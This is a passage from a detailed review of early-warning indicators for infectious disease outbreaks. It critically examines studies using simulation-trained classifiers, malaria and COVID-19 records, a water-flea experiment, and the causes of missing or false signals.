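| DENV-1 | About a year before the 2009 outbreak | A small rise in cases around 1998 |
| DENV-2 | 18 months before the 2006 outbreak took off | 1998, with only a small outbreak |
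| DENV-3 | About six months before the 2008 outbreak | Roughly 1999 to 2004, around a small outbreak in 2001 |
| DENV-4 | About four months before the late-1998 outbreak | 2007, when the virus returned to the island |

The score gave some warning of every sizeable outbreak, but for every serotype it also raised an alarm at another time. For DENV-3 it stayed above the limit for about five years, even though the worst week had only 22 confirmed cases. An agency could hardly remain on alert that long. The score also could not predict the return of DENV-1 in 2007, because no cases had occurred for years. For the DENV-2 outbreak of 2006, the score gave a better warning than a regression line fitted to the logarithm of cases.

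### A network trained on different kinds of noise

Brett and Rohani chose the indicators in advance. A neural network can instead learn its own features from the case series. Chakraborty, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *An early warning indicator trained on stochastic disease-spreading models with different noises*. In 2021, Bury and colleagues had trained a network on random equations from no particular field, but it did no better than chance on a disease model.

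Chakraborty and colleagues used the same network design but trained it on 100,000 simulations of the SIR model with white, environmental or demographic noise. White noise adds random shocks of constant size, and environmental noise adds shocks proportional to the number of people in each group. In some simulations the transmission rate rose linearly until R0 reached 1, and in the others it rose too slowly for R0 to reach 1. One version of the network used the last 500 points of each series, and another used the last 100.

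The 500-point classifier had an AUC of about 1 on new simulations with each kind of noise and on an SEIR model absent from its training. Autocorrelation had an AUC above 0.85 with white or demographic noise and in the SEIR model. With environmental noise, variance did better than autocorrelation, with an AUC of 0.82. The tests were small, with ten series approaching a transition and ten others from each model.

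The team also tested the methods on real data, using daily COVID-19 cases in Edmonton, Canada. They found seven periods in which the estimated R_eff stayed below 1 for at least eight weeks before reaching 1. The 100-point version had an AUC of 0.71. The 500-point version, the general network, variance and autocorrelation all scored below 0.5. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the 500-point version's failure to the shortness of the real series.

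An AUC of 0.71 from only seven series of each kind is weak evidence. If the series were independent, its standard error would be about 0.14, so the result is compatible with chance. The comparison series are odd because they also lead up to the threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues made them by cutting the last four weeks off the same seven stretches. About half of the network's predictions for these series were "approaching". The scoring rule counted those as false alarms, but a health agency might call them good early warnings.

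### Thirty-two classifiers and two kinds of features

Gao and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the same noisy SIR models to test whether simpler methods suffice. They described each time series in two ways. The first used five indicators associated with critical slowing down: standard deviation, coefficient of variation, autocorrelation, skewness and kurtosis. The second used 22 general features from a standard toolkit, such as the longest run of values above the mean and the longest run of successive decreases. Combining these two feature sets with four sets of simulations and four learning algorithms gave 32 classifiers.

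On new simulations, all 32 classifiers had an AUC above 0.99 when the series ran up to the threshold. The AUC fell when the data ended earlier, to about 0.7 in the worst cases. With windows of 100 points, classifiers using the five indicators kept an AUC near 1 if the data ended less than 50 points before the threshold, while those using the 22 features did so only if the data ended within 30 points of it.

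Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on real outbreaks using stretches of COVID-19 data that ended when the estimated R_eff reached 1, 19 from Singapore and 194 from 18 countries. For non-outbreaks, they used 1,200 overlapping pieces of the 2003 SARS record from Hong Kong, taken after R_eff had fallen below 1 for good. Two logistic regression classifiers that used the five indicators, one trained with white noise and one with environmental noise, classified all of these series correctly. They also had an AUC of 1 on the Edmonton data, including the shortened series.

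The other 30 classifiers put this perfect score in context. The supplement to the preprint, Gao, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), *Early detection of disease outbreaks and non-outbreaks using incidence data*, lists the accuracy of each. (The preprint used a slightly longer stretch of SARS data than the published article.) A selection:

| Features | Algorithm | Noise in training | COVID-19, 18 countries | COVID-19, Singapore | SARS, Hong Kong |
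|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 indicators | Logistic regression | White | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 indicators | Logistic regression | Environmental | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 indicators | Logistic regression | Demographic | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 indicators | Logistic regression | Mixed | 1% | 21% | 16% |
| 5 indicators | Nearest neighbours | White | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 22 features | Logistic regression | White | 0% | 0% | 100% |
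| 22 features | Nearest neighbours | White | 96% | 100% | 0% |

Many classifiers gave nearly every real series the same label, whichever disease it came from. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives a series the label of the simulations most similar to it, classified all the SARS series as approaching outbreaks. Logistic regression trained with demographic noise classified all the COVID-19 series as non-outbreaks.

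Gao and colleagues chose the two best classifiers by their performance on these same real data, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on the next outbreak. The COVID-19 and SARS tests also do not isolate the approach to a threshold. All the outbreaks are COVID-19 series, which count new infections, and all the non-outbreaks are SARS series, which count people currently ill. A classifier could separate them without detecting anything about R_eff. The same differences could explain why the two classifiers still called every COVID-19 series an outbreak when Gao and colleagues removed the final week, a result they interpret as a week's lead time.

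Classifiers using either the 22 features or the five indicators were almost perfect on simulations, but the best results on real data came from those using the five indicators. Gao and colleagues suspect that the classifiers with 22 features had overfitted, which here would mean they had learned peculiarities of the simulations that real epidemics lack.

### When real epidemics differ from the simulations

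Since the training data come from transmission models, a classifier has no reason to work on epidemics unlike those the models produce.

Brett and Rohani tested how well their method works when the assumptions in their simulations are wrong. Waning immunity tends to raise R_eff quickly at first and then more slowly, while a virus adapting to its host tends to raise it slowly at first and then more quickly. Weights trained on a mixture of both patterns did about as well on each pattern as weights trained on that pattern alone. Performance fell when population size, imports and reporting drifted during the series, but the original weights still did about as well as weights retrained on such data.

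Their best reply was to train a score without simulations, using the three main indicators on the whooping cough records, and apply it to the other diseases. It detected the plague outbreak on the same day as the simulation-trained score, and the mumps and dengue outbreaks within two months of that score's detection dates. For predicting whooping cough, training on the whooping cough records was also only slightly better than training on simulated data. The simulation-trained score therefore probably did not depend on details of the simulated mumps-like disease.

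Brett and Rohani's model leaves out seasonality, which affects every disease in their tests on real data, and assumes that everyone mixes equally. The three indicators with the most weight in the score rose in some of the five measles models and fell in others. The score combines the indicators and may be steadier than any one of them, but running it on all five models would be a good test.

The noisy SIR simulations are further from reality. Chakraborty and colleagues set the death rate equal to the recovery rate, at 1 per time step, so simulated people live about as long as an infection lasts. Births replace susceptible people almost at once, which doesn't happen in any human disease. The simulations also have no imported cases, so only the noise keeps the disease from dying out below the threshold. Without disease, the simulated population settles at about 100, while the real series come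 from cities and whole countries. This difference affects the standard deviation, one of the five indicators, which grows with the size of the counts.

The type of noise in the training simulations can strongly affect a classifier's performance. Logistic regression missed every COVID-19 outbreak when trained on simulations with demographic noise, but got a perfect score when trained on simulations with white noise. Demographic noise is the most natural description of a rare disease, so we would expect the opposite result if realistic training data explained the classifier's success.

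### Larger simulations since 2025

Newer work uses a broader range of simulations, but mostly for tasks other than predicting epidemic onset. Leon (2026), in *Koopman Representations for Early Outbreak Warning and Minimal Counterfactual Intervention*, simulates individuals who move around a grid and infect others in the same place. A classifier uses the first days of each run to predict whether the final share of people infected will exceed a set level. It performed well near the tipping point, but it was trained and tested on simulated epidemics. It also uses data from after the disease has arrived, so it predicts which introductions will take off, not when R_eff will pass 1.

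*Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) combines simulations with historical records of many diseases to train a single model to forecast cases. *Reservoir* (2026) is a large collection of simulated epidemics made for such training. Public health agencies in several countries already use Mantis, a forecasting model trained entirely on Reservoir.

*Reservoir* deals with forecasting next month's cases, but its simulations could also help with detecting an approaching threshold. They include the true reproduction number at every moment, which real records never include. Researchers could use them to test classifiers on epidemics that another team designed. This would be a harder test than new runs of the researchers' own models, on which these classifiers scored close to 1.

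## The record on real outbreaks and in experiments

Computing an indicator directly from case reports needs no simulated training data, so anyone with a long enough record can try it on a past outbreak, but few people have. Tredennick and colleagues still called such studies scarce in 2022, and the 2025 West Nile virus study *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks* cites the large data requirements as a limit on practical use. Harris, Hay and Drake (2020), in *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, list what a test needs: regular counts over tens to hundreds of generations of infection, an outbreak, and some way to tell when the disease reached the threshold, which is the hardest of the three to obtain.

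### Malaria on two Kenyan tea plantations

A company hospital on two fairly isolated tea plantations in Kericho recorded malaria cases, diagnosed by blood smear, from 1965 to 2002. The drug chloroquine had controlled malaria there, but resistant parasites spread in Kenya from the early 1980s. In April 1993, the monthly count jumped to about two and a half times its previous record. The setting suits the theory well because the cause was gradual, few people moved in from outside, and the number of people entitled to treatment stayed constant.

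Harris and colleagues assumed that the approach to the threshold ran from December 1981, when chloroquine still worked fully, to April 1993. They removed the trend from the monthly counts, computed ten indicators over a 40-month window and measured each indicator's rise with Kendall's tau. To see how often chance would produce such a rise, they shuffled the counts 10,000 times and calculated tau for each shuffled series. They repeated the test for each month from April 1985, using only the data up to that month, as a surveillance office would have had to.

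| Indicator | Tau, 1981–1993 | p-value, 1981–1993 | Signal appeared, months before April 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocovariance | 0.89 | 0.008 | 15 |
| Decay time | 0.74 | 0.033 | About 24 |
| Variance | 0.79 | 0.039 | 4 |
| Index of dispersion | 0.71 | 0.063 | Never |
| Autocorrelation | 0.74 | 0.064 | About 24 |
| Step-to-step change in variance | 0.46 | 0.153 | About 65, but it soon disappeared |
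| Mean | 1.00 | 0.157 | Never |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.54 | 0.168 | Never |
| Skewness | 0.15 | 0.415 | Never |
| Kurtosis | −0.02 | 0.505 | Never |

Harris and colleagues count five of the ten indicators as successful because each had a p-value below 0.05 at some point in the last eight years. Only three have a p-value that low when it is calculated over the whole period.

Even those three p-values are probably too low, because shuffled counts lack the autocorrelation of a real case series. A 40-month window can also easily produce a steady trend. The mean rose almost without interruption, but it rose as steadily in about one in six shuffled series.

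Testing ten indicators in each of 97 successive months also gives 970 chances of a low p-value. Harris and colleagues say future work should look into correcting for multiple overlapping tests. The signal 65 months ahead, which vanished after a few months, may well be due to chance. If it was real, its lead time was close to the longest that Delecroix and colleagues found in their review.

The other lead times, of four to 24 months, are times to onset, which Harris and colleagues took as the month of the spike because they had no separate estimate of when the reproduction number passed 1. If growing resistance had pushed the reproduction number past 1 in 1991, for example, most of these signals would have come at or after the threshold. They would still have been useful to the plantations, but they would not be evidence of critical slowing down before the threshold.

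The study covers one outbreak and has no comparison site, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. The nearly 17 years of records from before resistance spread would have made a natural comparison, but the main analysis starts in December 1981.

### Three definitions of a COVID-19 wave

COVID-19 provided many more outbreaks to test. The second waves of 2020 suit the theory better than the first, because restrictions had brought the reproduction number below 1 in many countries before it rose again. *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* (Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) dated the waves by the reproduction number. *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021) dated them by the shape of the case curve. *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals* (Looker, Rock and Dyson, 2025) mainly tried to predict when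 a wave would peak.

| Study | Data | Event | Hits | False alarms | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbio and colleagues | People currently infected, 10 countries or regions | Reproduction number rises above 1 | AUC of variance about 0.7 in six places, below 0.2 in four | Counted in the AUC | 5 days at best |
| O'Brien and Clements | Daily new cases, 24 countries | Smoothed case curve starts to rise | 72% of waves, including late alarms | No rate given | 14.6 days for the first wave, 13.2 for the second; third detected 5 days late |
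| Looker and colleagues | Daily new cases, 315 local authorities in England | Peak around Christmas 2020 | 271 of 315 | No rate given | By region, 23 days in the East of England and 4 in the Midlands |

### Slow and fast second waves

Proverbio and colleagues tested whether the indicators work in the conditions where they should in theory. They first excluded places with very few cases and places where more than 5 per cent of tests were positive, because a high positive rate meant that many infections probably went unrecorded. For most of the remaining places, they estimated the number of people currently infected by subtracting deaths and recoveries from the running total of cases. They then calculated four indicators for each day, using the 14-day window ending on that day.

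In six places, they judged that the reproduction number had risen fairly slowly or that the random fluctuations were close enough to a normal distribution, and in most of these both were true. These were Austria, Luxembourg, Singapore, South Korea, the Veneto region of Italy and the Australian state of Victoria. Denmark, Israel, Japan and Nepal fitted the theory less well. The ranges below cover two ways of removing the trend:

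| Indicator | AUC, six favourable places | AUC, four other places |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.67–0.71 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.52–0.53 | 0.28–0.50 |
| Skewness | 0.47–0.55 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.36–0.40 | 0.04–0.10 |

In the favourable places, only the variance performed clearly better than chance. In the other places, the variance tended to fall as the threshold approached, which would have falsely reassured officials watching for a rise. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* likewise found that indicators generally fell before the second wave.

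An official could not have known in advance which group a country belonged to, because Proverbio and colleagues measured how fast the reproduction number rose up to the date it crossed 1 and judged the noise from the complete series, including the second wave. The favourable group shows that the method can work under suitable conditions, but the study doesn't provide a way to recognise those conditions in time.

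The AUC values also need careful interpretation. Proverbio and colleagues scored individual days, counting those from 30 days before the crossing to five days after it as positive and all earlier days as negative, so a rise in variance just after the crossing counts as a success. Because days within one country are not independent, the favourable result rests on only six outbreaks. The negative days come largely from the first wave and its aftermath, when the variance was changing for other reasons. For Israel, which crossed the threshold on 1 June, they all fall before early May.

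The poor result for autocorrelation is less surprising. Even with independent daily counts, an autocorrelation estimated from 14 values would have a standard error of about 0.27, which is large compared with the changes one hopes to detect.

The longest lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, which ran more than 70,000 tests a week in a population of about 600,000. Proverbio and colleagues say they could not estimate lead times reliably in general. They also used a late date for when the reproduction number crossed 1, the first day on which the estimated probability that it exceeded 1 reached 100 per cent. An official would probably have become worried when that probability reached 80 or 90 per cent, and the lead time measured to that day would have been shorter.

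### From one wave to the next

O'Brien and Clements tested an alarm rule that combined three indicators. They put the standard deviation, autocorrelation and skewness on a common scale and added them. The alarm sounded when the total exceeded its average so far by two standard deviations on two consecutive days. After each wave subsided, they discarded the old data and started again, because a large past wave would otherwise hide the next one.

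In the United Kingdom, this rule missed the first wave, detected the second 48 days early and detected the third ten days late. Across all locations, the combined indicator missed 28 per cent of waves, compared with 37 per cent for variance alone, 43 per cent for skewness and 53 per cent for autocorrelation. Averaged over all the indicators and their combinations, the miss rate was 62 per cent for the first wave, 27 per cent for the second and 22 per cent for the third.

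The low miss rate for the third wave is misleading because the combined indicator detected that wave, on average, five days after it started. Late alarms evidently count as detections, so the share of waves with any advance warning must be lower than the 72 per cent that the combined indicator detected.

The average lead times also exclude missed waves. In Europe, the combined indicator gave an average of 26 days' notice of the first wave, the longest of any region, but it missed that wave in 78 per cent of countries. In Asia the average was 19 days, but the indicator missed the first wave in only 20 per cent of countries, which would surely have been more useful to a government.

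O'Brien and Clements did not expect critical slowing down before the first wave, because no approach to the threshold preceded it. Yet the alarms raised for the first wave came about as early as those for the second. O'Brien and Clements suggest that the indicators also respond to rapid growth in cases. This is plausible, particularly because the researchers did not remove the trend, but it means that an early alarm alone is not evidence of slowing down. The indicators missed far fewer second waves than first waves, which fits the theory better than the timing of the alarms does.

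The article gives no false-alarm rate, and its design would make false alarms hard to recognise. Each stretch of data begins after one wave and runs into the next, so the first alarm counts as a warning however early it comes. For the United Kingdom, O'Brien and Clements restarted the calculation on 7 July 2020, found an alarm around 29 July, and dated the second wave to 15 September. A chance fluctuation in late July would also have counted as a successful warning. The September date comes from a smoothed case curve, and the reproduction number may have passed 1 well before then, so it is unclear whether the alarm came before that threshold was crossed.

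### Warning of the peak

At the peak of a wave, the effective reproduction number falls below 1 because susceptible people have become scarcer or contacts have decreased. Looker and colleagues asked whether indicators can warn of this peak. Hospitals would want such a warning, but predicting a peak is a different task from predicting the start of a wave.

The study used seven-day totals of COVID-19 cases from June 2020 to December 2021 and subtracted the regional average from each local authority's figure. An alarm was triggered when the variance of this difference, over a seven-day window, was more than two standard deviations from its long-run average on three consecutive days. The alarm came before the Christmas 2020 peak in 271 of the 315 local authorities. Most of the 44 failures were in places where cases levelled off without a clear peak. Alarms tended to come first in the East and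 South East of England, where the more transmissible Alpha variant probably originated.

A much simpler detector might also achieve a success rate of 86 per cent. Variance between local authorities usually grows with case numbers, so it rises during almost any wave. Every wave eventually peaks, so an alarm that detected only a fast rise in cases would also come before most peaks. Looker and colleagues accepted any alarm after the end of October, or after the previous crossing if that was later, so the timing did not have to be precise. The three-day rule adds little protection against chance, since successive totals and windows overlap almost completely.

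The indicators were worse at anticipating renewed growth. Looker and colleagues say that seemingly no local authority or region had a warning before the reproduction number rose above 1 in March 2021. They also simulated 10,000 epidemics in which the reproduction number started below 1 and rose, and the indicators gave a warning before it reached 1 in only 15 per cent of them. They think even these early warnings were due more to low case numbers than to critical slowing down.

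Those simulations are a hard test, though, because R0 rises quickly. With the parameters for the Alpha-like virus, it climbs from 0.5 to 1 in about 14 days, while an infection lasts 15 days on average, including the latent period. The result therefore applies mostly to sudden changes, such as the end of a lockdown.

Looker and colleagues found that hospital data can replace case reports. They examined three peaks in each of England's seven health regions. The variance of hospital admissions gave a warning of 18 of these 21 peaks, and the variance of occupied beds gave a warning of 17, even though people reach hospital some time after infection. The variance between local authorities within a region gave a warning of all 21.

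### The broadest test

A 2025 preprint, *Early warning signals of emerging infectious diseases*, covers far more outbreaks than all of these studies together. It tests 19 indicators on 184 case series from 134 regions, with 390 outbreaks of 31 diseases. The researchers looked for trends in the indicators and also used time-to-event analysis, which estimates the time until an event occurs. They conclude that both approaches reliably warn of outbreaks, and that combining the most accurate indicators works better still. The average lead time was 18 to 21 days.

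Lead times were longer for pathogens with long incubation periods and in countries with higher income, education and life expectancy. The researchers suggest that starting surveillance earlier might lengthen lead times further. They consider 18 to 21 days enough to put control measures in place. That may be enough time to isolate patients or spray against mosquitoes, but it is very little for a vaccination campaign.

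The abstract gives no false-alarm rate, and an average lead time means little without one. If an alarm with no predictive value went off at random, once every 20 days on average, the last alarm before each outbreak would still come 20 days ahead on average. The abstract also does not define an outbreak. If an outbreak starts when cases exceed some fixed number, for example, an alarm 20 days earlier could be a response to cases that are already rising. The preprint does not seem to have been published in a journal.

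### Water fleas in warming tanks

Past outbreaks have no control group, so we can't test whether the variance in Kericho in the 1980s would have risen even if chloroquine had still worked. Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* as the first experimental test of early-warning signals for an epidemic. They used data from an experiment on the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a gut parasite, *Ordospora colligata*, which spreads through spores in the water.

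The experiment had eight populations, each with roughly 150 to 240 large animals at the start. Four stayed at 10°C, which is too cold for the parasite to sustain itself. The other four started at 10°C and warmed by half a degree every 15 days. According to a model of the parasite's life cycle, R0 passes 1 at 12°C, which these populations reached on day 60. Every third day, the experimenters removed 12 animals from each population and checked them for infection. They replaced the 12 with nine uninfected animals and three from a stock in which almost half were infected, so that imports of the parasite continued throughout.

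Jarvis-Cross and colleagues calculated the indicators over 15-day windows up to day 60. They accepted a rise as a signal only if it was stronger than about 95 per cent of chance results in each of four tests, which makes their standard much stricter than the one for Kericho. The results for the mean and the variance were:

| Population | Temperature | Tau of the mean | Tau of the variance | Signal |
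|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 0.05 | 0.05 | None |
| 2 | Constant | −0.10 | −0.10 | None |
| 3 | Constant | 0.74 | 0.73 | None |
| 4 | Constant | 0.77 | 0.77 | Mean and variance |
| 5 | Rising | 0.28 | 0.28 | None |
| 6 | Rising | 0.71 | 0.73 | None |
| 7 | Rising | 0.83 | 0.79 | Mean and variance |
| 8 | Rising | 0.65 | 0.76 | Variance |

The variance detected two of the four approaching epidemics and raised one false alarm in four controls. The mean detected one epidemic and also raised one false alarm. The index of dispersion, the coefficient of variation, the autocovariance and the step-to-step change in variance gave no signal in any population. Autocorrelation, decay time, skewness and kurtosis could not be computed because too many samples contained no infected animals.

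Jarvis-Cross and colleagues conclude that false positives may make the indicators unreliable. But with only four populations of each kind, the experiment could hardly have led to any other conclusion unless the indicators were nearly perfect. The AUC of the variance was 0.69, since the warming population had the higher tau in 11 of the 16 pairs. If warming had no effect, an AUC at least this high would still occur about 24 per cent of the time, so the data are compatible with a useless indicator, though also with a fairly good one.

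Their simulations are more informative. They ran the parasite model 1,000 times at constant temperature and 1,000 times with warming, recording every infected animal every day. Even with these complete data, the AUC was only 0.65 to 0.69 for the mean and 0.56 to 0.63 for the variance, depending on the window and the period. When they sampled 12 animals every third day, as in the experiment, the AUC fell to 0.62 for the mean and to 0.46 for the variance, which is slightly worse than chance. More frequent sampling would therefore have helped only a little.

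The speed of the warming probably explains much of this. Spores stayed in the water for about 35 days on average before the experimenters removed them, and the two groups' temperatures differed for only 45 days before the threshold, so the parasite had little more than one spore lifetime to respond. All eight populations also started almost free of infection and then received infected animals every three days. Infections would climb at first even at a constant temperature, which looks like a warning signal. A fairer test of the theory would let infections settle first and then warm the water over a year or more.

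The experiment also bears on the debate about removing trends. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues found that subtracting a smoothed average exaggerated some trends and reversed others, so they relied on the raw data. In a series this short, the usual procedure would have led an analyst to draw conclusions from patterns that the smoothing had created.

### Hindsight and real time

The studies of Kericho and COVID-19 are all retrospective, as are Brett and Rohani's tests on mumps, whooping cough, plague and dengue, so none provided a warning before an outbreak. Several teams imitated real-time use by calculating each day's or month's indicator only from earlier data, but they still knew that an outbreak had followed and could adjust their methods accordingly. Looker and colleagues, for example, chose their window lengths after trying several on the same pandemic data.

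*Phylogenomic early warning signals for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic waves*, a 2024 study, illustrates how much such choices matter. Its indicators come from the family trees of virus samples in the United Kingdom, not from case counts. The researchers tested 1.38 million combinations of indicators and settings on seven waves. Only 40,720 of them, about 3 per cent, gave at least one correct warning of every wave. One of the best had an average lead time of 5.4 days. Someone choosing the settings before the first wave would have been unlikely to pick one of those 3 per cent, and settings that worked for all seven waves might still fail in a later one.

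Prospective tests of outbreak alarms are possible. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* describes a machine-learning system that combines Google search trends with surveillance data. It ran in all 50 US states from August 2024 through the following season, covering influenza-like illness and hospital admissions for influenza and respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections in infants. It detected 98 per cent of outbreak onsets and 97 per cent of peaks. But these diseases return almost every winter, so there were many earlier outbreaks of the same kind on which to train the system. In Kericho in 1992, there had been no earlier malaria outbreak since chloroquine resistance began to spread, so a malaria officer had none to learn from.

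## Why the signal can be absent or false

Some warnings would fail even with better data. Misdiagnosed cases and short records can hide a real signal, but sometimes a disease crosses the epidemic threshold without critical slowing down, and sometimes the variance rises when no threshold is near. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews ecological examples of these last two cases and treats them as a separate problem from signals that are too weak to detect.

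### A second wave before the first has died down

COVID-19 in Europe in the summer of 2020 is the best-documented case. In *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues estimated R_eff in 27 countries from daily case reports. For each country, they analysed the period from the lowest R_eff after the first wave to its highest value after it rose back above 1. They subtracted a four-day average from the case counts and computed ten indicators over 15-day windows. They then measured each indicator's trend with Kendall's tau and compared it with the values from 500 series simulated from a fitted statistical model with constant parameters.

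Across the individual countries, 270 tests found 22 significant rises and 61 significant falls in the indicators. In Germany, where R_eff climbed from 0.77 to 1.22 in 52 days, one indicator rose and six fell. The chosen period should have favoured the indicators because it extended past the threshold, where in theory the mean and variance keep rising.

R_eff rose too fast for the theory to apply. In a typical country it went from about 0.77 to 1.28 in six weeks. Case numbers keep pace with R_eff only while 1 − R_eff is larger than √(b/γ). At that rate of increase, if an infection lasts ten days, R_eff must be below about 0.65. In 22 of the 27 countries, it was above 0.65 even at its lowest.

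A first wave that is still fading can also hide the signal. Dablander and colleagues simulated an SEIR epidemic in a million people, with R_eff falling from 3 to 0.5 within 25 days, staying there for 25 to 200 days and then climbing to 1. Up to 20 infections a day arrived from outside. With their values for the latent and infectious periods, an outbreak at an R_eff of 0.5 shrinks by a factor of e about every 26 days. If 10,000 people are infectious when R_eff reaches 0.5, about 3,900 of those infections or their successors remain after 25 days, 1,500 after 50 and five after 200. Imports alone would sustain about 400. Because of this lag, a bifurcation delay on the way down, the case count after 25 days mostly reflects the old wave, which hides small disturbances around a settled level.

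When R_eff stayed at 0.5 for 200 days, every indicator except kurtosis and the coefficient of variation performed well. When it stayed there for only 25 days and then rose quickly to 1, the scenario closest to what happened in Europe, many performed poorly. The mean still had an excellent AUC, but a test for a significant rise detected almost nothing. This is because the mean fell whether or not a second wave was coming, but less steadily if one was. If tau were about −0.6 before a second wave and −0.9 without one, the AUC would be close to 1 even though no series showed a rise. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by comparing simulations of both, but a health ministry has only one observed series, which would fall in either case.

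Dablander and colleagues conclude only that the indicators fail when one outbreak follows closely on another. O'Brien and Clements were more hopeful about second waves, but their warnings were for the visible rise in cases, which comes after R_eff reaches 1. Dablander and colleagues also suggest that estimating R_eff and forecasting when it will reach 1 might be as easy and more reliable. Even if that forecast were correct, a wave might not follow, since in several countries R_eff hovered around 1 or fell back.

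### A jump past the threshold

Critical slowing down occurs only if R_eff approaches 1 gradually. If a government lifts restrictions and R_eff jumps from 0.7 to 1.3 overnight, all earlier case reports reflect an R_eff of 0.7, so no statistic computed from them can reveal the change. Boettiger and colleagues reach the same conclusion about large external shocks to ecosystems, which nobody can predict without monitoring the external cause. When the cause is a government decision, the date is known in advance.

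A new variant is more misleading, because the average R_eff can climb smoothly without any critical slowing down. Suppose 1,000 people have an old variant with an R_eff of 0.8, ten have a new one with an R_eff of 1.2, and infections last a week. Total infections fall for eleven and a half weeks, to about 200, half of them with the new variant. Meanwhile the average R_eff rises gradually from 0.80 to 1.00, as it would if a single variant were approaching the threshold. But an extra cluster of the old variant fades as fast in week 11 as in week 1, and the new variant was above the threshold from its first case. Laboratories that distinguish the two could see the new one growing by 22 per cent a week long before the total turned upwards.

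R_eff also passes through 1 at the peak of every wave. Looker and colleagues argue that the fluctuations around that crossing can obscure such changes in COVID-19 data, including the effect of a new variant or a relaxed restriction. The lack of warnings before England's renewed growth in March 2021 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

If the disease is absent when R_eff jumps, the bifurcation delay still leaves some time to act, but there is very little time if a variant is already spreading locally.

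### Rising variance far from any threshold

Variance can also grow because one part of a system drives another much more strongly than it is driven in return. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, reduce the effect to two equations. One can picture n as the deviation from normal case numbers in a city and r as the deviation in the surrounding region (the city and region are an illustration, not theirs):

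dn/dt = −αn + r/κ + noise

dr/dt = κn − αr + noise

Deviations in each place fade at rate α. The city affects the region with strength κ, and the region affects the city with strength 1/κ. The two eigenvalues are −α + 1 and −α − 1 for any κ, so the system loses stability only when α falls to 1.

With α = 2 and κ = 10, a deviation of 1 in the city pushes the region's deviation up to 1.9 before both die away. Mathematicians call such a system non-normal. Its independent patterns of disturbance, the eigenvectors, are not at right angles, so a mixture of two patterns can grow for a while even though each of them is fading. Constant noise keeps setting off these excursions. The formula that Troude and colleagues derive for the variance of r, with their noise parameter set to 1, gives these values (the autocorrelations follow from the same equations):

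| System | α | κ | Slowest rate of fading | Variance of r | Autocorrelation of r, one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, far from the threshold | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Lopsided, far from the threshold | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| Very lopsided, far from the threshold | 2 | 10 | 1 | 8.9 | 0.51 |
| Balanced, near the threshold | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.87 |

An analyst who tracked only the variance would think the very lopsided system was closer to the threshold than the system that really is close. Troude and colleagues call this effect a pseudo-bifurcation (*Pseudo-bifurcations in stochastic non-normal systems and the limits of early-warning signals*, published in 2026). They argue that systems with more than one variable generally pass through such a regime before a real bifurcation, so the indicators make the threshold look nearer than it is.

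Their claim that autocorrelation is equally misleading seems too strong. The correlation time they estimate from the initial slope of the autocorrelation does grow without limit as κ rises. But in the example, the autocorrelation at a lag of one time unit never exceeds 0.53, whatever the value of κ, while near a real threshold it approaches 1. Fitting the whole decay, as O'Dea and colleagues do, should therefore be less likely to give a false warning than tracking the variance. The real data in the pseudo-bifurcation paper are brain recordings from epileptic seizures, so they don't show how often the problem arises in epidemics. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, make the broader point that some classes of systems always show warning signals despite having no critical transition.

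### The same effect as a forecast of waves

The SIR model is also non-normal. One extra infectious person uses up susceptible people at a rate proportional to the susceptible share, while one extra susceptible person adds infections at a rate proportional to the infectious share, which is usually far smaller. Looker and colleagues (2026) worked out how this asymmetry affects the variance during an epidemic, when the system is not at equilibrium.

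In one example, R0 stays at 4, infections last 14 days, and 40 per cent of people are susceptible at the start, so R_eff begins at 1.6. The variance in the number infectious peaks twice, even though R0 never comes near 1. The first peak comes before cases peak, while possible epidemics are still diverging from one another. The second is smaller and comes when the eigenvalues alone would predict shrinking fluctuations. It arises because the eigenvectors rotate as the epidemic progresses, which feeds variance into the number infectious. Simulations with 10,000 and 100,000 people agreed well with the theory. With 1,000 people, some outbreaks took off much later than others, which smeared out the second peak.

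Troude and colleagues see these signals as a source of false alarms, while Looker and colleagues see them as a way to anticipate waves and peaks. They disagree mostly about which event to warn of. A rise in variance at an R0 of 4 is a false alarm for a ministry asking whether R0 is nearing 1, but it might be useful to a hospital that wants to know when cases will peak.

The signal is harder to use in practice. Looker and colleagues measured variance between thousands of runs of the same epidemic, but a country has only one. They acknowledge that averaging over time cannot replace comparing runs while the epidemic is changing, unless several similar places provide parallel time series.

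Neither paper gives much reason to distrust the indicators for a rare disease in a single well-mixed population. When almost nobody is infected, new infections hardly reduce the number of susceptible people, so the number infected follows a single equation, with no second variable to amplify its fluctuations. Non-normal growth matters more during a wave, for endemic diseases, and where one group infects another far more than it is infected in return.

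### Looking only at outbreaks that happened

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that researchers make a mistake similar to the prosecutor's fallacy when they test early-warning indicators only on systems that went on to collapse. A prosecutor commits this fallacy by showing that an innocent person would very rarely match the evidence, then treating this as proof that someone who matches is very unlikely to be innocent.

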